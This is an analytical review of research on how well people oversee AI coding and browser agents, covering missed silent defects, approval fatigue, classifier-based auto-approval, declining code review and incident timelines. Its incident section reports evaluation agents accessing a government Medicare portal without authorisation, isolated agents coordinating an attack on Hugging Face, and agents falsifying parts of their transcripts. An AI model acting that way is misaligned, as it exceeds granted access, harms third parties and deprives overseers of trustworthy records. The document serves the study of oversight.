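The process can still reveal some errors, especially missing steps. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the task required checking the reviews to see whether the reviewer had a child, and the agent had never read them. The process is much less useful for spotting steps that the agent carried out badly.

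The green check marks in these studies had a different weakness because they followed the agent's trace. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green check, and the reviewer saw the agent's own claim in a form that people associate with an independent test. Five green marks can also look like five separate confirmations, although they all come from the same agent.

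One participant said that the check mark made the system seem "100% confident". Another accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think incorrect marks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence, but they didn't test a version without the marks.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Getting the same total as the agent is reassuring, but it does not show whether the youth price was real.

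Task boards need separate marks for the agent's report and for automatic checks, and these marks could also help people catch errors. Adding a written explanation seems less promising. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident about both. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall.

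The gap between confidence and accuracy also appears when people write code with AI. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

### Silent defects that pass the checks

Separate tests would make check marks more trustworthy, but people can also infer too much from a genuine pass. After their interviews about careless checking, Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python.

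Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect but passed the automatic checks in two, and had a defect that made it fail the checks in the other two. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

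Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that their solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The success rate depended heavily on the defect. In a billing task, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In a timetable task, it merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended, and only 1 of 12 fixed that. Average confidence was similar on the two tasks, at 4.50 and 4.08. With different defects, the overall rate could easily have been well above or below 39%.

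The researchers also traced how far each person got towards finding the defect:

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this path.

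Almost all participants checked something, but the most common failure was not checking anything relevant to the defect. Many reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In the billing task, neither check would necessarily have exposed the defect, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't recognise it.

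A general reminder to review the code would therefore have been redundant for most participants, who were already doing so. Pointing out a requirement that no test covered might have helped more. One participant noticed without prompting that the supplied example didn't test whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike. They tested it, and the program failed.

### Who found the defects, and when

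Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have exposed the missed defects. It does give an idea of how long successful review takes. A developer could handle between five and six results an hour at the pace of the tasks where the defect was fixed, compared with about ten at the pace of those where it was missed.

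When people fixed a defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. Keystroke counts would therefore be a poor measure of oversight, as would counts of messages or approvals. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish between the two cases.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for defects people fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings worked best for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people used the scale differently.

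Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did, which suggests that delegating work doesn't by itself teach people to check it.

Participants also improved during the session. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how well their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They did extra checking on about 92% of tasks in both halves, but in the second their checks were better targeted and they were more likely to understand the results.

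Participants may have improved because they saw their results. One participant had been sure of three solutions, learned that one had failed, and began to suspect a trap. But all of them saw their results, so practice could explain some of the gain. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had visibly failed its checks. When a correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9%). This fits the theory that people become complacent when automation works well, but the 11 tasks came from just six people. Across all the silent defects, participants fixed almost the same share before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

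Warnings don't solve the problem either. Long and colleagues cite a study in which most developers missed planted faults, and many accepted them despite explicit warnings.

### Watching a browser agent on manipulative websites

Supervisors can also watch an agent while it works, when they can still prevent some of the harm. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a confusing question about sharing data or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart.

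Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on eight others. They supervised it by watching recordings of its runs, with the agent's text on one side and the browser on the other. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

The paper reports that people supervising Operator were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. Its own table shows that they did better in only ten tasks and worse in two. In the other four, everyone avoided the manipulation, whether or not they supervised Operator.

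Supervision may also deserve less of the credit than these numbers suggest. In an earlier phase, Operator worked without a supervisor on the same sites. It avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, supervisors could do well on the 11 just by letting the recording play. On those tasks they avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time. The five on which Operator had asked for help were also the five on which supervisors did worst:

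| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised or played down | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary account registration | 40% | 25% |

Each of the five percentages comes from only about a dozen people, but in three of them, supervisors fell for the manipulation at least half the time. An agent that hands over a decision at the right time helps only if the supervisor then notices what is wrong.

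Supervisors also noticed less of the page. They said they hadn't noticed anything manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. One said the agent had clicked on a product and added, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's text and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice.

Participants could avoid a manipulation without noticing it because they often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping is sensible when shopping online, but it would be wasteful after an hour of coding, because the developer would throw away the run without knowing whether anything was wrong or what to ask for next time.

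The participants watched one recording at a time and couldn't correct the agent. With several agents running, a supervisor would see even less of each page, but being able to take over might help.

### Prompts that make people check before accepting

If people see only what the agent directs them to, an interface could require them to consider something the agent didn't point out before they accept the result. Researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions. Ghosh and colleagues found that questions about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance more than the alternatives they tried.

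Participants first judged whether an AI-written plan and draft were ready to use. The assumptions group then chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed to include it. They could pick from suggested assumptions or write their own, and no answer counted as wrong. Afterwards, all participants judged the plan and draft again.

Three of the five plans contained a planted error: an incorrect step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. The draft always repeated the error, so thinking about the plan could reveal what was wrong with the draft. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the prompt would help catch an agent that departs from a good plan, as the refund agent did when it switched to the list price.

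Results from other fields are mixed. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing prompts failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations in a study where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The prompts worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. In another study in the same summary, people judged information better when the AI put its assessment as a question than when it explained its reasoning or gave no feedback.

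Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier research in which the prompts that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or complicated. Someone supervising several agents would see these prompts many times a day and might start answering them by reflex, as with approval requests.

It may be better to show prompts only for results backed by little evidence. In the billing task, software might have detected that no test included a refund and asked the developer what the total should be after one. Supplying a number is harder to do by reflex than confirming that you have reviewed the code. Dissanayake and colleagues propose similar support but haven't tested it.

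### Reviewing several agents' work

These experiments show how well people judge one agent's work, or three runs at once in the aquarium study, but none compares different numbers of agents. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on a larger team in a laboratory, where a person worked with several agents on three experiments and caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors.

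The person often spotted problems that called for scientific judgement, especially by looking at charts of the results, while the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs. The person also made mistakes. They once said that the team had collected no data yet, and an agent corrected them after finding the files. The division of labour between the person and the agents seems sensible, but the record covers only errors that somebody caught and corrected, so we can't tell from it how many everyone missed.

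The missing experiment would vary both the number of agents and the design of the review screen, then count the errors people catch. For example, some participants would review one agent's work and others would review the work of four. Half of each group would see an ordinary trace, and the other half would see linked requirements. The number of agents needs to vary because a reviewer with four agents might use the time the screen saves to move on to the next result instead of looking more closely.

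Such an experiment would also need to include correct work, because a participant who rejects everything catches every error. Participants should rate their confidence in each decision to show whether an interface design makes them more accurate or only more confident.

The proportion of faulty work also matters, because people who expect most of an agent's work to be good will probably look less closely. Half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, and two thirds of the programs in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had a defect.

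Doing all this would take a large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 54% to 70%, researchers would need about 140 judgements of faulty work for each review design, even if every judgement were independent. The last Magentic-UI study had 24. If only one result in 20 were faulty, which might be more realistic, participants would have to review about 2,800 results with each design to see 140 faulty ones.

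## Approvals, code review and incidents in deployed systems

Software logs each time a developer answers an approval request or merges a pull request, so companies have records of far more review decisions than an experiment could collect. These logs cover real projects over many months, but nobody marked beforehand which requests were dangerous or which changes were wrong.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

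Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the rate as 93%. Both figures are the company's own, and it published them while explaining why an automatic check should replace most of the prompts.

Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The rate alone can't show how carefully users review requests. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. The first reads every request and refuses nine of the dangerous ones, plus 21 harmless ones because another approach would be better. The second refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the second will probably approve all ten dangerous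 requests.

To tell these developers apart, a company would need separate approval rates for dangerous and harmless requests. It could also measure how long people look at a request before they answer, since somebody who approves a long, unfamiliar command in half a second can't have read it. Other useful measures are whether people approve more as a session goes on and how often they later undo something they allowed.

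In the logs, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than other approval requests do, and they may reject a sound plan for reasons of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment on whether users approve dangerous commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

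This is fairly strong evidence that people approve commands without reading them, though the code wasn't the testers' own, and they might have taken more care with their own projects. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but it could also have arisen because testers who clicked quickly from the start were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

### From approving each action to interrupting

Many users stop approving actions one by one as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for users with around ten sessions.

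Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may simply be because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or give it missing information in about 3% of turns, but the logs don't show how many turns needed this help.

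The same study offers some support for the view that most requests are harmless. Only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API appeared to be irreversible, again by Claude's own classification. At that rate, though, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take eight irreversible ones, and somebody has to notice a mistake among the others before it can be reversed. There was at least some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, perhaps because complex tasks have too many steps to approve individually.

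Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used its bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that still reached a person.

### A classifier in place of the person

In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. In this mode, a language model checks the riskier actions and blocks those it judges unacceptable. The agent then looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

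The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. Willison agrees that this is better than constant prompts, but points out that auto mode would not have stopped the other 11%.

An earlier version of the classifier did somewhat worse, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's saved history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

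Anthropic also compared sessions in ordinary use, but this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

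The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flags in each mode. If it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto sessions, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would be harmful, which would reverse the ranking. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so readers can't rule this out.

Fewer approval prompts can mean more code to review. Anthropic says Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The company didn't assign people to the mode at random, so auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, but someone still has to review the extra code.

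### One company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of that stage comes from a business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

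| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

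Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Other things were also changing at the company, so the researchers' main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, a rise of about 46%.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. If the percentages in the table apply to the same starting period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

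The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with people having a fixed amount of time for close review. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully and found nothing to say. But the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reading each one properly should have taken longer.

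Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less attention than other code. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The decline in review therefore affected the company's code generally.

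This company was keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. Whether their reviewers come under as much strain will depend on how fast output grows relative to the number of available reviewers.

### What public repositories add

Open-source projects let researchers compare many more teams. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61%. People took part in reviewing about 16%, and other AI agents alone reviewed most of the rest.

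Much of the apparent neglect of agents' work in these figures comes from differences between the projects that use agents and those that don't. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the humans' had no recorded review. People took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans', calculated from the paper's counts.

About 26% of human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's pull requests. The remaining comments weren't all careful criticism, since the researchers counted even a brief "thanks" as human review.

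A pull request with no recorded review may still have been checked, because the developer who started the agent can read the code on their own computer and merge it without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, but this doesn't show how much of the code the submitters checked themselves.

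Projects also seem to choose which changes to merge without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost nothing unreviewed. Among projects that sometimes do, the share of agents' pull requests that went unreviewed was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human work, the shares ranged from 8% to 14%. The wrong tax figure in the invoice example was in a test, so tests can need review even though they don't run in the finished product.

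Studies of review time have had mixed results. *3100 Opinions* found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merging than human ones in every month it covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging on average, although pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than human ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took longer. That comparison adjusted for author and size and measured time from the first human review, so it differs from measurements of overall time in open-source projects. In those projects, agents may get simpler tasks, and a change that nobody reviews can merge immediately.

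*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, and the median gap was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people whose work got little review. Review rates were lowest for people the paper calls "fleet operators", a term that suggests they run many agents. Other people reviewed about 50% of this group's work in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written pull requests. The rate later fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

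Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request in that analysis, including those without detectable AI. This fits the pattern at the software company, where reviewers had more to read and commented on a smaller share of all changes.

### Why flat revert rates prove little

As human review declined at the company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A revert undoes an earlier change and is a common sign of faulty code, so one might expect reverts to rise if human review caught many errors. The share of pull requests that merged stayed fairly stable, going from 91% to 85%.

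A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change. The share of changes that end in a revert is therefore:

revert rate = share with a defect × share of defects noticed × share of noticed defects undone by a revert

The number of reverts can stay the same while more defects go unnoticed. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes have a defect, and people notice half of these and revert half of those they notice. That gives ten reverts and 20 unnoticed defects. Later, 80 of 1,000 changes have a defect, but people notice only a quarter and again revert half of those they notice. There are still ten reverts, but now 60 unnoticed defects. Developers who rarely read the code may well notice fewer defects in it, so less review could let more defects through without increasing the number of reverts.

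Developers can also repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He et al. looked for such repairs in the 7 and 14 days after developers merged AI-written code, and found that the developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files, and a silent defect can easily last longer than two weeks.

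Less reassuringly, the researchers estimate that at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The company's data can't show whether developers were using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or were fixing new ones.

The flat rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues interpret them the same way. Even if quality did hold steady, that wouldn't show that human reviewers catch errors. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the agents may have made fewer mistakes, or the human reviews may never have caught many.

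### How long unwanted actions went unnoticed

Incident reports show how long it took to discover an unwanted action, which repositories usually don't. The two best-documented cases of 2026 both involved OpenAI agents running in the company's internal evaluations, without the full safeguards of its public products. Neither case involved an ordinary user at a task board.

On June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia), an agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

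- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, up to 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past runs.
- OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for the portal on September 10, another 29 days later.
- The agency's staff first saw the email on September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness on September 15.

The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Nobody at the agency appears to have noticed the access before the email arrived. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government's investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect the access.

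In the other case, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack that began on July 11 against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

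Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind it on July 20, nine days after the attack began.

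OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. An internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The evaluation continued. Part of the problem was that people didn't stop the agents, even though they had information before the attack that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in the company's public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response, so it can't confirm how the company noticed the problem.

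METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. Even after the fact, they couldn't read them all and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under review had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. A supervisor who investigates a suspicious session therefore needs logs that the agent can't alter.

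These delays may not be typical. Undiscovered incidents don't appear in any report, so the known cases may give too favourable a picture. Chance also played a part in the discovery of the Medicare access, since OpenAI started its review partly because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

### Getting a miss rate from real work

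Logs can show how people behave over months when they work with their own code and colleagues are waiting for the result. No short experiment could have shown that the typical reviewer wrote comments at the same rate for more than two years while approvals without comment accumulated. Incidents can also reveal failures that a researcher wouldn't think to plant, and delays far longer than any laboratory session.

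In experiments, researchers know the errors in advance, so they can count the ones people miss. They can also assign people to interfaces at random, whereas Claude Code's users chose their own permission settings.

A company could combine some of these advantages by auditing a random sample of its merged changes. Suppose experienced developers closely re-examine 300 changes, without knowing how the first reviewer handled each one, and find serious defects in 12. The company could then estimate that about 4% of its merged changes (plausibly about 2% to 7%) contain a serious defect that such an audit can find. The audit would take about 54 hours at 10.8 minutes per change, the average time Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent when they fixed a silent defect.

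To learn whether human review makes a difference, the company would also have to randomly choose which changes get a close review. Otherwise, reviewers will probably focus on the riskiest changes, so close review could appear to make code worse.
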